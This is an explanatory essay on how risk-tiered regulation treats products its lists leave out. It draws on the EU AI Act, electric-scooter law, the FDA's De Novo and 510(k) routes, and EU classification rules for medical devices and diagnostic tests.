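# How risk-tiered AI laws treat systems that fall outside their lists

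## How tiered laws sort products and what they leave over

A risk-tiered law sorts the products or activities within its scope into classes by the harm they could do, and imposes heavier duties on the more dangerous classes. Governments regulate medical devices, chemicals, vehicles and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) in this way. The main attraction is efficiency, since inspectors have limited hours and paperwork for harmless products protects nobody. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues describe how a Treasury-sponsored review of 2005 led the British government to make its regulators set their priorities by risk. When Gordon Brown announced the change, he dismissed the old approach of "100% form-filling and 100% inspection" as wasteful.

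According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page, the EU AI Act bans unacceptable-risk uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, are subject to almost no mandatory requirements. The minimal-risk class has no list of its own. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes it as a residual category, which includes every system that the other classes leave out.

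Every tiered law leaves some products over, because legislators fill most classes by naming products, substances or uses and attaching specific duties to them. Some products don't exist yet when the list is written, and others are too rare to be worth listing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, explains that precise rules usually cost more to create, while general standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. It therefore makes sense to write detailed entries for common products and leave rare ones to a broader provision. The remainder is everything within a law's scope that none of its named categories covers. The default class is the class, with its duties, that the law gives to the remainder. A legislature chooses a default even if it never discusses the remainder.

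### An everyday example: the electric scooter

British road law has special rules for electric bicycles but none for electric scooters. *Powered transporters*, guidance that the British government last updated in July 2020, explains that scooters are still covered by the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines a motor vehicle as "any mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads". This definition is a catch-all, meaning a provision that covers unlisted things through a general test or, in other laws, through an official's decision. By default, a new kind of motorised vehicle therefore falls into the same class as cars and motorcycles, with requirements for insurance, registration, vehicle tax, technical standards and a driving licence. The guidance acknowledges that scooter riders will find these requirements very difficult to meet, but the High Court has still applied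 the definition. It ruled in 2000 that a petrol-driven scooter was a motor vehicle, and in 2002 it upheld the conviction of an electric scooter's rider for driving without insurance.

Grandfathering means exempting what was already on the market when a law began. In Britain, a classic car made without seat belts can still carry passengers, though the government's page *Seat belts* says that children under three can't travel in it and older children must sit in the back. Intended purpose means the use that a manufacturer or provider states for its product. In EU medical device law, that statement can decide the product's class. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices* explains that manufacturers classify their own devices by comparing the intended purpose in their labels, instructions and sales material with a set of rules. A scooter maker who prints "for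 private land only" on the box is also stating an intended purpose, but the British guidance is based on how the machine is built and powered, so the label makes little difference on a public road.

Ireland, New Zealand and Britain have each made a different exception to the default rules for scooters. Ireland's parliament passed the Road Traffic and Roads Act 2023, which created a new category, powered personal transporters, that need no motor insurance. The Oireachtas (2024) recorded that they may use public roads once detailed regulations are in place. In New Zealand, an official made the exception by notice. The NZ Transport Agency's *E–Scooters (Declaration Not to be Motor Vehicles) Notice 2023* (2023) declares that scooters are not motor vehicles if they have a footboard, two or three wheels no more than 355 mm across, a long steering handle and at most 300 watts of power. It renewed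 a notice in which the NZ Transport Agency (2018) first exempted scooters built like traditional children's toys from registration as motor vehicles. Britain has run trials of rental scooters since July 2020, and Musa (2026), in *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*, counts five extensions, the latest to May 2028. Private scooters remain illegal on British public roads.

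### Five designs for the remainder

Legislators can presume that unlisted things are safe. The AI Act does this with minimal-risk systems. As Gasiola and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, the burdens of regulating these systems would outweigh the benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) on medical devices similarly puts devices that do not enter the body in the lowest class unless another rule applies. A lowest class can still carry some duties, so the presumption of safety can be stronger or weaker.

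The opposite design treats a product as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Britain in practice treats scooters this way. The United States does the same with new types of medical device, which start in the strictest class but can move to a lower one through a procedure named De Novo.

A law can compromise by putting leftover products in a middle tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), on diagnostic tests such as blood and urine tests, has four classes from A (lowest risk) to D, and its Rule 6 puts tests that no other rule covers into class B. A middle default regulates some safe products too strictly and some dangerous ones too loosely, but each mistake is smaller than it would be if the default were at either end of the scale.

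Under universal registration, everyone who sells a product within the law's scope files information about it, and officials later use the files to decide which products are dangerous enough to need further control. EU chemical law works roughly like this for substances above a certain tonnage. This shows officials the whole market, including the parts they had not thought to worry about. But sellers must also file a form for every harmless product, which is close to the blanket approach that risk classes were supposed to replace.

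Finally, the law may let an official bring unlisted things under control or exempt them, one at a time, as in New Zealand. This is the quickest design when the official uses the power. It also needs a second default that applies until the official acts. In New Zealand, that default is the strict one. The NZ Transport Agency's *Low powered vehicles* page says that all powered vehicles outside its list need registration and a licence. Segways and scooters above 300 watts count as motor vehicles but cannot meet the standards, so they may not use the road.

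### Who has to prove what

The choice between a strict and a lenient default settles who bears the burden of proof as well as a product's first class. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) contrasts two kinds of American agency. Agencies that screen, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with new food additives, keep a product off the market until its maker proves it acceptable, so the FDA can refuse an additive because its safety is unknown. Agencies that set standards, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), leave business alone until they can justify a rule. In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court held OSHA to this second role by requiring it to show a significant risk, rather than requiring employers to show that their workplaces were safe. Many products have been proved neither safe nor dangerous, and for them the burden of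 proof determines the outcome.

Under screening, the maker bears the burden of proof, so it pays for the tests and loses from delay. Under standard-setting, the agency bears the burden and pays, while the maker gains from delay, which a good lawyer may be able to prolong indefinitely. Huber meant this as a criticism of screening. A pesticide that costs $20 million to test and would earn $19 million never reaches the agency, however safe it is. But the same facts are also a good argument for a strict default. A firm usually knows its own product better than any official does, and if it wants to leave a strict class, it has a strong reason to hand over evidence. Under a lenient default it has no such reason, and the agency must find evidence of danger alone.

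Huber's more troubling objection is that keeping out a new product may preserve a worse one. New products mostly replace old ones, which tend to be regulated more gently because regulating them visibly burdens firms and voters. His example is a plastic drinks bottle that the FDA banned because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The agency had no power to weigh that risk against the danger of glass bottles, which had been exploding and injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. The objection applies more to strict defaults combined with generous grandfathering than to strictness itself. Huber also asserted that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace, but the examples in his essay don't establish this.

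*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, goes further and proposes leaving new technology largely to the general tools of the common law. It describes a repeated pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which wonder gives way to fear and then to brittle legislation that protects incumbents. On this view, the law still applies under a lenient default because injured people can sue. Huber, though a critic of regulation, acknowledged that victims often cannot prove what caused their injury, that lawsuits produce erratic results, and that courts compensate only people who have already been harmed.

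Strict defaults can also fail in practice because people may ignore them. Allchorne, Folan and colleagues (2026), in *Private E-scooters back on the agenda as minister calls for updated laws*, report that Britain's transport minister admitted in February 2026 that "the genie is out of the bottle". People across the country ride private scooters in public places despite the ban, and they cannot insure them. Such a ban burdens careful people while much of the danger remains.

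### When a strict default costs less

A small calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the share of new, unlisted products that are dangerous. Let L be the loss from leaving a dangerous product uncontrolled, minus the cost of controlling it. Let C be the cost of controlling a safe product, including delay and lost sales.

Under a lenient default, the average cost per new product is p × L, because only the dangerous ones cause a loss. Under a strict default that works perfectly, it is (1 − p) × C, because only the safe ones suffer needlessly. The strict default is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to

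p > C / (C + L).

The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer devised it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the expression above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat malaria on a modest suspicion but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

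With invented values of C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 3 of every 100 new products are dangerous, a strict default loses 97 units on the safe ones and a lenient default loses 60 on the dangerous ones, so the lenient default is better. If officials then create a quick exit from the strict class for safe products that cuts C from 1 to 0.25, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. The strict default now loses only about 24 units, so it is better even though the number of dangerous products is the same.

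Listing dangerous products faster, by contrast, favours leniency. The figure L = 20 assumes that a dangerous product does net harm of 4 units a year and that officials need five years to list it. If they can list it in fifteen months, L drops to 5 and the threshold rises to about 16.7%.

| Exit for safe products | Listing of dangerous products | C | L | Strict default is cheaper when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
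| Slow | Slow | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Quick | Slow | 0.25 | 20 | 1.2% |
| Slow | Quick | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Quick | Quick | 0.25 | 5 | 4.8% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, so the first and last rows lead to the same default, even though each mistake in the last row does a quarter as much harm. The choice of default therefore matters less for a government that can move products quickly in both directions.

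### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows p for a kind of product that has only just appeared. If it might be 1% or 10%, the first row of the table supports either default. For AI, regulators have not even settled what to count. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has specified in measurable terms what risk is acceptable. Legislators who agree on the facts may also disagree about the weights. One who counts each injury twice as heavily as a colleague does will put L at 40 and the threshold at 2.4%. The default also affects what anyone can learn about p. A total ban yields little evidence of how a product behaves in ordinary use, which is one argument for supervised trials. London's had recorded no deaths involving a rental scooter by September 2026, according to Musa.

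The formula also assumes that the law doesn't affect the share of dangerous products, but firms change their products in response to legal classes. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, recall that Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of a small 2001 model so that it counted as a light truck and escaped the stricter rules for passenger cars. If the default is lenient, some makers of dangerous products will redesign them just enough to fall outside the list, and p in the remainder will rise.

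The calculation works least well for irreversible harm. It lets twenty small savings offset one large loss, which is reasonable for money but much less so for deaths or for a contaminant that nobody can recall. Officials can usually loosen a control that proves too strict, but they cannot undo such harm, which is a good reason for caution when L might be enormous. Yet caution can also cause irreversible harm. Huber pointed to patients who waited years for drugs that other countries had already approved, and later approval does not help those who died in the meantime.

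## How US medical device law treats new types of device

The strict US default for new types of medical device is based on the three classes in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The classes differ in how much control the FDA needs to be reasonably sure that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA's rule on De Novo requests sets out the tests (FDA, 2021). Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registering the business, labelling the product properly and reporting injuries. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need more, but the FDA knows enough about them to write special controls for the whole type, for example a performance test or a required warning. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval, in which the maker has to prove that its particular device is safe and effective.

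When the FDA itself decides to put a type of device in class III, it must find that there is too little information to rely on general or special controls. It must also find that the device supports life, is of substantial importance to health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

### Why novelty alone leads to class III

Section 513(f)(1) of the Act requires neither finding for new types of device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) explains that these devices enter class III by operation of law, "regardless of the level of risk they pose". A device avoids this automatic classification only if it belongs to a type that was on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, or that the FDA has since put in class I or II. A new kind of tongue depressor that matched no existing type would start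 in the same class as a new artificial heart.

This default is a pure form of Huber's screening model, because the FDA does not have to show that a new device is dangerous. It also gives devices that were on the market in 1976 a lasting advantage, since a new product that resembles one of them can avoid the default. A firm whose device is automatically in class III can apply for premarket approval, or it can try to get the device out of that class by showing that it resembles an older one (the 510(k) route) or that lighter controls are enough (the De Novo route).

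### Comparison with a device already on sale

Under the 510(k) route, named after another section of the Act, the maker notifies the FDA before selling the device and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the device legally belongs to the predicate's type rather than a new one, and is subject to the same class of control.

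A firm can make a De Novo request if the FDA finds that its device has no identifiable predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Any of these findings means that the device is new. A firm that fails only because its test results were too weak generally can't use De Novo, because it already has a predicate and needs better data.

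### The De Novo route

Congress created De Novo in 1997 to spare the FDA and manufacturers the work of premarket approval for devices that lighter controls could handle. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, a firm originally had to file a 510(k) and receive a finding that its device was not equivalent to any existing one. It then had 30 days to request a lower class. Firms therefore had to file a 510(k) even when they knew their device had no predicate. In 2012 Congress let firms go directly to De Novo, and in 2016 it removed the 30-day limit for those that still filed a 510(k) first.

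The 2021 rule, which took effect in January 2022, fixed what a request must contain and allowed the FDA to turn away incomplete ones. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes the steps:

1. The firm may ask for early feedback, which the FDA strongly recommends, on whether a predicate exists and what evidence it will want.
2. The firm files a request that proposes class I or II, lists the known risks and explains which control deals with each one. It includes laboratory data and, where relevant, clinical data.
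3. The FDA checks within 15 days that the file is complete.
4. Reviewers look for an existing type that would cover the device. If they find none, they assess its benefits, risks and proposed controls.
5. If they need more evidence, they stop the clock and send a letter. The firm has 180 days to answer, with no extensions, or the FDA deletes the request.
6. The FDA grants or declines the request.

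The burden of proof stays with the firm throughout. The FDA can decline the firm's request because the device is too dangerous for lighter controls or because the data are inconclusive. The device then stays in class III, and the firm can gather more evidence and try again or apply for premarket approval.

De Novo is open only to devices that are in class III because they are new. If the FDA has already examined a type of device and decided that it belongs in class III, the firm has to ask for reclassification under other provisions.

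### How each grant adds to the list

A De Novo grant lets a firm sell its device. The FDA also writes a regulation that defines the new type of device, gives its class and, for class II, states the special controls. The device can then serve as a predicate, so competitors with similar products can use the 510(k) route. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision, partly to help those competitors.

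IDx-DR was one of the first AI devices to go through this process. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No eye doctor has to read the images. The maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2018. The grant created a class II type called "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that include clinical performance data and user training. Two rival systems were then cleared without their makers having to argue again that such software belonged in class II. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 through a 510(k) that cited IDx-DR as its predicate, and AEYE-DS in 2022.

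A firm that wants to sell a new type of device has a reason to bring the FDA the evidence for adding it to the list, whereas most lists grow only when officials find time to amend them. The weakness is that the first firm pays for an entry that its competitors can use. The firm still has a head start, and under the 2021 rule the FDA keeps its file confidential until it grants the request, but after that much of the file is open to public disclosure.

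### Fees, times and results

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page gives the fees for the year that began in October 2026. Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report* gives the number of authorizations in 2025.

| Route | Standard fee | Small business fee | Authorizations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 3,238 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 27 |
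| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 41 |

In the earlier calculation, De Novo lowers C, the cost of controlling a safe product. Its fee is less than a third of the fee for premarket approval, and it usually takes much less time. But the FDA clears about 120 devices by comparison with a predicate for each one that it classifies through De Novo. The class III default therefore directly governs few products, and its main effect may be to make firms look hard for a predicate. AI devices fit this pattern. The FDA had authorized more than 1,300 of them by the end of 2025, far more than De Novo could account for, since the FDA grants only a few dozen De Novo requests a year across all of medicine.

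The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) tracks De Novo requests by fiscal year of arrival. Its figures run to 30 June 2026 and cover requests that the FDA's device centre accepted for review.

| Fiscal year of receipt | Accepted | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn or deleted | Pending | Decided within 150 FDA days | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
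| 2023 | 83 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 94% | 270 |
| 2024 | 72 | 29 | 18 | 25 | 0 | 99% | 248 |
| 2025 | 62 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 92% | 278 |

Fewer than half of the De Novo requests accepted in 2023 and 2024 ended in a grant. The process is therefore demanding, though about a third of the requests ended because the firm withdrew or didn't answer in time, not because the FDA refused them.

The FDA's target for these years was to decide 70% of requests within 150 days, counting only its own time, and it far exceeded that. The target rises to 80% for requests received in fiscal 2026 and 90% for 2027. However, the Act allows only 120 days, and the FDA averaged between 121 and 132. Many decisions also come just before the 150-day mark. For requests from fiscal 2025, the 40th percentile was 148 days and the 80th was 150.

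Firms account for about half of the total time, so faster reviewers alone would not make De Novo quick. Firms spent an average of 146 days answering questions on the 2025 requests, and many used nearly all of the 180 days the FDA allows.

De Novo requests used to take much longer. The average total time fell from 651 days for requests from fiscal 2009 to 386 days for those from 2011 and 186 days for those from 2013. The direct route probably helped, but the average had started falling before Congress created it. The average rose again to 369 days for requests from 2021. More recently, requests have become more complete. The FDA turned away 30% of them at the first check in fiscal 2023 and under 7% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The 2021 rule may have contributed, as may the electronic form that the FDA made compulsory in October 2025.

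The investment bank BTIG counted 14 De Novo grants in the first half of 2026, about as many as the year before, and found that the time to a decision rose by just over 8% (MedTech Dive, 2026). Premarket approvals took an average of nearly 599 days, although a few outliers raised that figure, and 510(k) clearances took about 156 days.

The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) estimates that the De Novo rule will cost industry about $0.6 million over ten years, all of it for time spent reading the rule. The FDA's economists assumed that about 300 likely applicants would each spend about two hours on the rule's 26,000 words, at $123.96 an hour, and that 17,000 registered manufacturers would each spend a quarter of an hour learning the basics. They gave no figure for the benefits because they lacked data on how many patients use De Novo devices and what earlier access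 is worth to them. Because they used the existing De Novo route as their baseline, their estimate doesn't measure the cost of the strict default itself, which a legislator choosing a default would most want to know.

### Stretching the comparison

A firm with a somewhat new device has strong reasons to present it as similar to an existing one. A De Novo request costs almost seven times as much in fees as a 510(k), takes considerably longer and is more likely to fail. In the FDA's radiology office, about 92% of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2023 with a final outcome ended in clearance, compared with 45% of De Novo requests across all offices. Part of that gap exists because devices with a good predicate are easier cases, but a firm with a borderline device would still prefer the 510(k) route.

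The substantial equivalence test limits how much a device can differ from its predicate, but small differences can add up over successive clearances. A device that the FDA clears through a 510(k) can itself become a predicate, so the next firm can compare its product with that device rather than with the original. Critics call this predicate creep. Suppose a first device detects 95% of cases, and each successor's detection rate is two percentage points lower than its predicate's, a difference that reviewers accept. The fifth successor detects only 85%, and nobody has compared it with the first device. Intended use can also broaden this way, if each product serves a slightly wider group of patients than the one before.

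Hip implants are the standard example of what can go wrong with the 510(k) route. DePuy used it to bring the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip, to the American market in 2005 without a clinical trial, then recalled the implant in 2010 after an unusually high share of patients needed a second operation. Each new hip had resembled earlier ones closely enough to be cleared, but that resemblance was poor evidence of how the ASR XL would wear inside a patient.

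Special controls can stop some of this drift. If the regulation for a type requires clinical data and a minimum level of performance, every later device has to meet those requirements, however many steps separate it from the original. A type created through De Novo with specific controls is therefore better protected against drift than one the FDA described loosely decades ago. The protection depends on how well the FDA foresees how later products will differ, which is hard for software that changes quickly.

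### Products sold as wellness or decision support

A firm can avoid all three classes if its product is not a medical device. The definition of a device depends largely on intended purpose, so the maker's description of the product matters far more than it does for an electric scooter. On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two boundaries of the definition, covering general wellness products and clinical decision support software.

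The wellness policy covers low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep and relaxation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance but still leaves these products unregulated. National Law Review (2026) reports that the FDA will not focus its oversight on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria.

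Blood pressure features show how hard it can be to separate wellness products from medical devices. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, because it considered the company's blood pressure feature an unauthorized medical device. Whoop maintained that the feature was for wellness. Six months later the FDA changed its policy to allow some features of this kind. The argument for allowing them is that millions of people check such numbers out of curiosity, and premarket review of every wristband would cost a great deal and add little safety. But a person with untreated high blood pressure may read the same number as a medical result, however the product is labeled. Makers of mental health chatbots can draw a similar line between wellness and treatment.

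Congress created the exclusion for decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the Act removed software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. In outline, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as a patient's records. It must also support recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

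In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the law to mean that software had to offer a list of options to be excluded. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, which is likely to be stronger when the machine proposes only one thing. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that industry and policymakers objected to this reading because it made developers build artificial choices into their tools, even where clinical guidelines clearly pointed to a single best course. The objection is a good one, because a doctor gains nothing from a second option that the guidelines reject and may even be misled by it.

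The 2026 guidance allows a single recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate". It does this through enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against these tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute. The tools remain devices in law, and one of a new type would presumably still be in class III, even though the FDA would not require its maker to do anything about it. A later FDA could withdraw the policy without going to Congress. Covington also notes that the FDA did not define how a developer should judge what is clinically appropriate.

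Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* includes an example relevant to language models. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a health professional reviews and finalizes it. Software that analyzes the scan itself fails the first statutory condition and is still a device. The two tools differ in whether a person has already looked at the image, but they could recommend the same diagnosis for the same patient, and an error in either could do the same harm if the radiologist misses it.

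Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended both revisions as a way for the agency to "adapt with the times". He expected them to encourage innovation and investment in AI and wearable technology, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA issued both revisions without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A further version of the decision support guidance replaced the first on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide* (2026).

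A product excluded from the device rules needs no De Novo request, so its maker submits no evidence, the FDA writes no special controls, and the next firm has no predicate to cite. As a result, the FDA's list of device types stops growing in the areas where software is changing fastest. This saves work on trivial products, but if a tool suggests diagnoses, the FDA will probably learn about problems only after doctors have used it on patients.

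Generative AI is even harder to fit into this scheme, because one model can answer questions that fall on both sides of these lines. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA's paper, including some about AI agents and some about files on foundation models, the general models that device makers build on. The FDA's paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency's existing legal powers cover the approaches it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for controls after a device goes on sale may require new powers.

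## How EU law classes the medical devices and tests its rules do not name

In the European Union, manufacturers classify a new medical device by general rules rather than by its resemblance to an older one, and these rules give every device a class. If no specific rule fits, that class is often the lowest, whereas in the United States it is the highest.

The EU's device regulation puts each device in class I, IIa, IIb or III. According to Crowell & Moring, the maker of a riskier device must involve a notified body before putting the CE marking on the device and selling it. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to check products. Makers of class I devices mostly do their own checking, but must still compile technical documentation, declare that the device meets the law, register it and follow up problems.

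### Twenty-two rules and several defaults

Annex VIII of the regulation contains 22 classification rules. Rules 1 to 4 cover devices that stay outside the body, and Rules 5 to 8 cover devices that enter it. Rules 9 to 13 cover active devices, which run on electricity or another outside source of energy. EU law also counts software as an active device. The remaining rules cover special cases such as contraceptives and nanomaterials.

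The maker's intended purpose for a device determines which rules apply. If several apply, the European Union requires the maker to follow the strictest. For example, a gauze dressing that soaks up fluid from a wound is in class I under Rule 4. If the maker adds an antibiotic to help the wound heal, Rule 14 also applies because the dressing now contains a medicine, so the dressing moves to class III.

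The strictest-rule principle applies only when more than one rule covers a device. For devices that no specific rule describes, Annex VIII has several defaults.

| Kind of device | Default class | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stays outside the body | I | 1 |
| Touches injured skin | IIa | 4 |
| Enters the body through surgery for under an hour | IIa | 6 |
| Implant, or stays in the body for over 30 days after surgery | IIb | 8 |
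| Substance that the body absorbs or disperses locally | IIb | 21 |
| Software | I | 11 |
| Other active device | I | 13 |

For most of the table, the default gets stricter as contact with the body gets closer or longer. This is sensible for unfamiliar devices. Even when little is known about a new kind of implant, it is clear that a surgeon will have to operate again if it fails. Contact is a much worse guide to the danger of software, which never touches the patient and does its harm through wrong advice.

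### Powered devices and software

Rule 13 puts all other active devices in class I. Electric hospital beds and powered wheelchairs are typical examples, although the FDA puts powered wheelchairs in class II. BSI, a British notified body and standards organisation, notes that Rule 13 is unchanged from Rule 12 of the older device directive. Under that directive, much stand-alone software fell into class I because no specific rule covered it.

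The Rule 13 default has also put some hardware in too low a class. The 2017 regulation covers some products without a medical purpose, such as hair-removal lasers and headsets that stimulate the brain with electric currents. The stricter rules for active devices refer to therapy and diagnosis, so they did not apply to these products, which fell into class I. In December 2022, at the request of several member states, the Commission used its power to reclassify devices and moved the brain stimulators from class I to class III. The Commission can use this power for misclassified products in general, but someone first has to notice the problem and ask.

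Legislators wrote a new rule for software. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

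Morrison Foerster expected a significant portion of stand-alone medical software to fall in classes IIa to III, because most software with a medical purpose informs some decision about diagnosis or treatment. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that Rule 11 has since pushed most medical software into higher classes, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions. The class I default for software remains, but it now covers little medical software.

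### Classifying two apps

Suppose a firm sells an app that examines a phone photograph of a mole and tells the user whether it looks like skin cancer. Because the app is meant for diagnosis, Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa. A false alarm could lead to unnecessary surgery, which points to class IIb, and a false reassurance could delay treatment until the cancer has spread, which points to class III. The strictest of these classes applies. The firm might reply that a doctor will examine the mole before anyone acts. EU guidance gives some weight to how far a decision depends on the software, so the word "may" in Rule 11 leaves room to argue about the exact class, but the firm could not plausibly argue for class I.

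A lifestyle app is harder to classify because its class depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does. For example, an app might record a woman's temperature and periods to estimate her fertile days. If the maker sells it as a diary and makes no medical claim, it isn't a medical device. If the maker sells it to help couples conceive, it is a device, because EU law counts products that support conception as medical devices. Supporting conception is neither diagnosis nor therapy, so the app counts as "all other software" and belongs to class I. If the maker sells the same calculation as contraception, Rule 15 puts the app in class IIb.

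These differences in class make some sense, because a wrong estimate matters more to someone who is trying to avoid pregnancy. But users can ignore the label on a conception app, as they can with wristbands that measure blood pressure, and no notified body will have checked whether the app's estimates are good enough for contraception.

### Laboratory tests: from a list to a default

EU law on laboratory tests comes close to a natural experiment, because legislators reversed the default for products already on sale. Directive 98/79/EC, from 1998, listed a few risky tests in two groups. List A included tests for HIV, hepatitis B and C and the main blood groups. List B included tests for rubella, a marker of prostate cancer, and blood sugar meters for home use. A notified body had to check the listed tests and any other tests for home use. Makers could certify all other tests themselves. The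 Commission estimated in 2021 that notified bodies checked only about 8% of the tests on the market.

This design's weakness became obvious in early 2020. Legislators in 1998 could not have listed tests for a coronavirus that did not yet exist, so makers could put the CE marking on tests for professional use without outside review. In March 2020, Spain sent back a batch of rapid tests that carried the marking but detected only about 30% of infections when Spanish laboratories checked them. Officials could have added coronavirus tests to the list, but hospitals needed tests within weeks.

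Regulation 2017/746 replaced the list with rules and put tests that no other rule covers in class B. It has applied since 26 May 2022, a year after the device regulation, according to the European Parliament. Class B is only one step above class A, the lowest, but that step is expensive because makers need a notified body for anything in class B. They can certify most class A products themselves, such as laboratory instruments and specimen containers. An ordinary vitamin test therefore needs outside review because no other rule covers it. The Commission estimates that the share of tests that need a notified body rose from about 8% to about 80%.

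The number of reviewers did not keep up with demand. In October 2021, seven months before the regulation was due to apply, only six notified bodies, based in three countries, were authorised to assess tests under it. EU legislators postponed the deadlines in January 2022 and again in 2024. When the European Parliament approved the second delay, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes adoption by European Parliament of measures to improve the availability* (2024) described it as a way to keep tests available to patients and healthcare providers. The same measures require manufacturers to warn authorities and the health sector if they expect to interrupt supplies.

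The table gives the deadlines for tests that makers had certified themselves under the directive and that now need a notified body.

| Class under the new rules | Original deadline | After the 2022 delay | After the 2024 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (highest risk) | May 2022 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| C | May 2022 | May 2026 | December 2028 |
| B, and sterile products in A | May 2022 | May 2027 | December 2029 |

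The delays apply only to tests that were already on sale, and only if their makers don't change them significantly. New tests have needed full review since May 2022. This temporary grandfathering favours old products over new ones, as Huber warned. A maker with a modest improvement may well keep selling the old test unchanged rather than wait for a review.

In the earlier calculation, a queue raises C, the cost of controlling a safe product, which weakens the case for a strict default. C would have been lower if the EU had approved enough notified bodies before applying the default. It is too early to judge the strict default's value, because many of the old tests won't have to pass review until 2028 or 2029. The pandemic also disrupted the changeover, so the default may not be the only cause of the shortage.

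### How a device's class decides its status under the AI Act

The AI Act uses these classes to determine which medical AI is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet both conditions in Article 6(1). The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which for medical devices means review by a notified body.

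A class I device normally fails the second condition, so any AI in it is not high-risk by this route, though it could still be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. If both apps use AI, they show how much can depend on the device rules.

| What the maker sells the app for | Device class | Notified body | High-risk through Article 6(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a diary | Not a device | No | No |
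| Helping a couple conceive | I | No | No |
| Preventing pregnancy | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| Checking moles for cancer | III | Yes | Yes |

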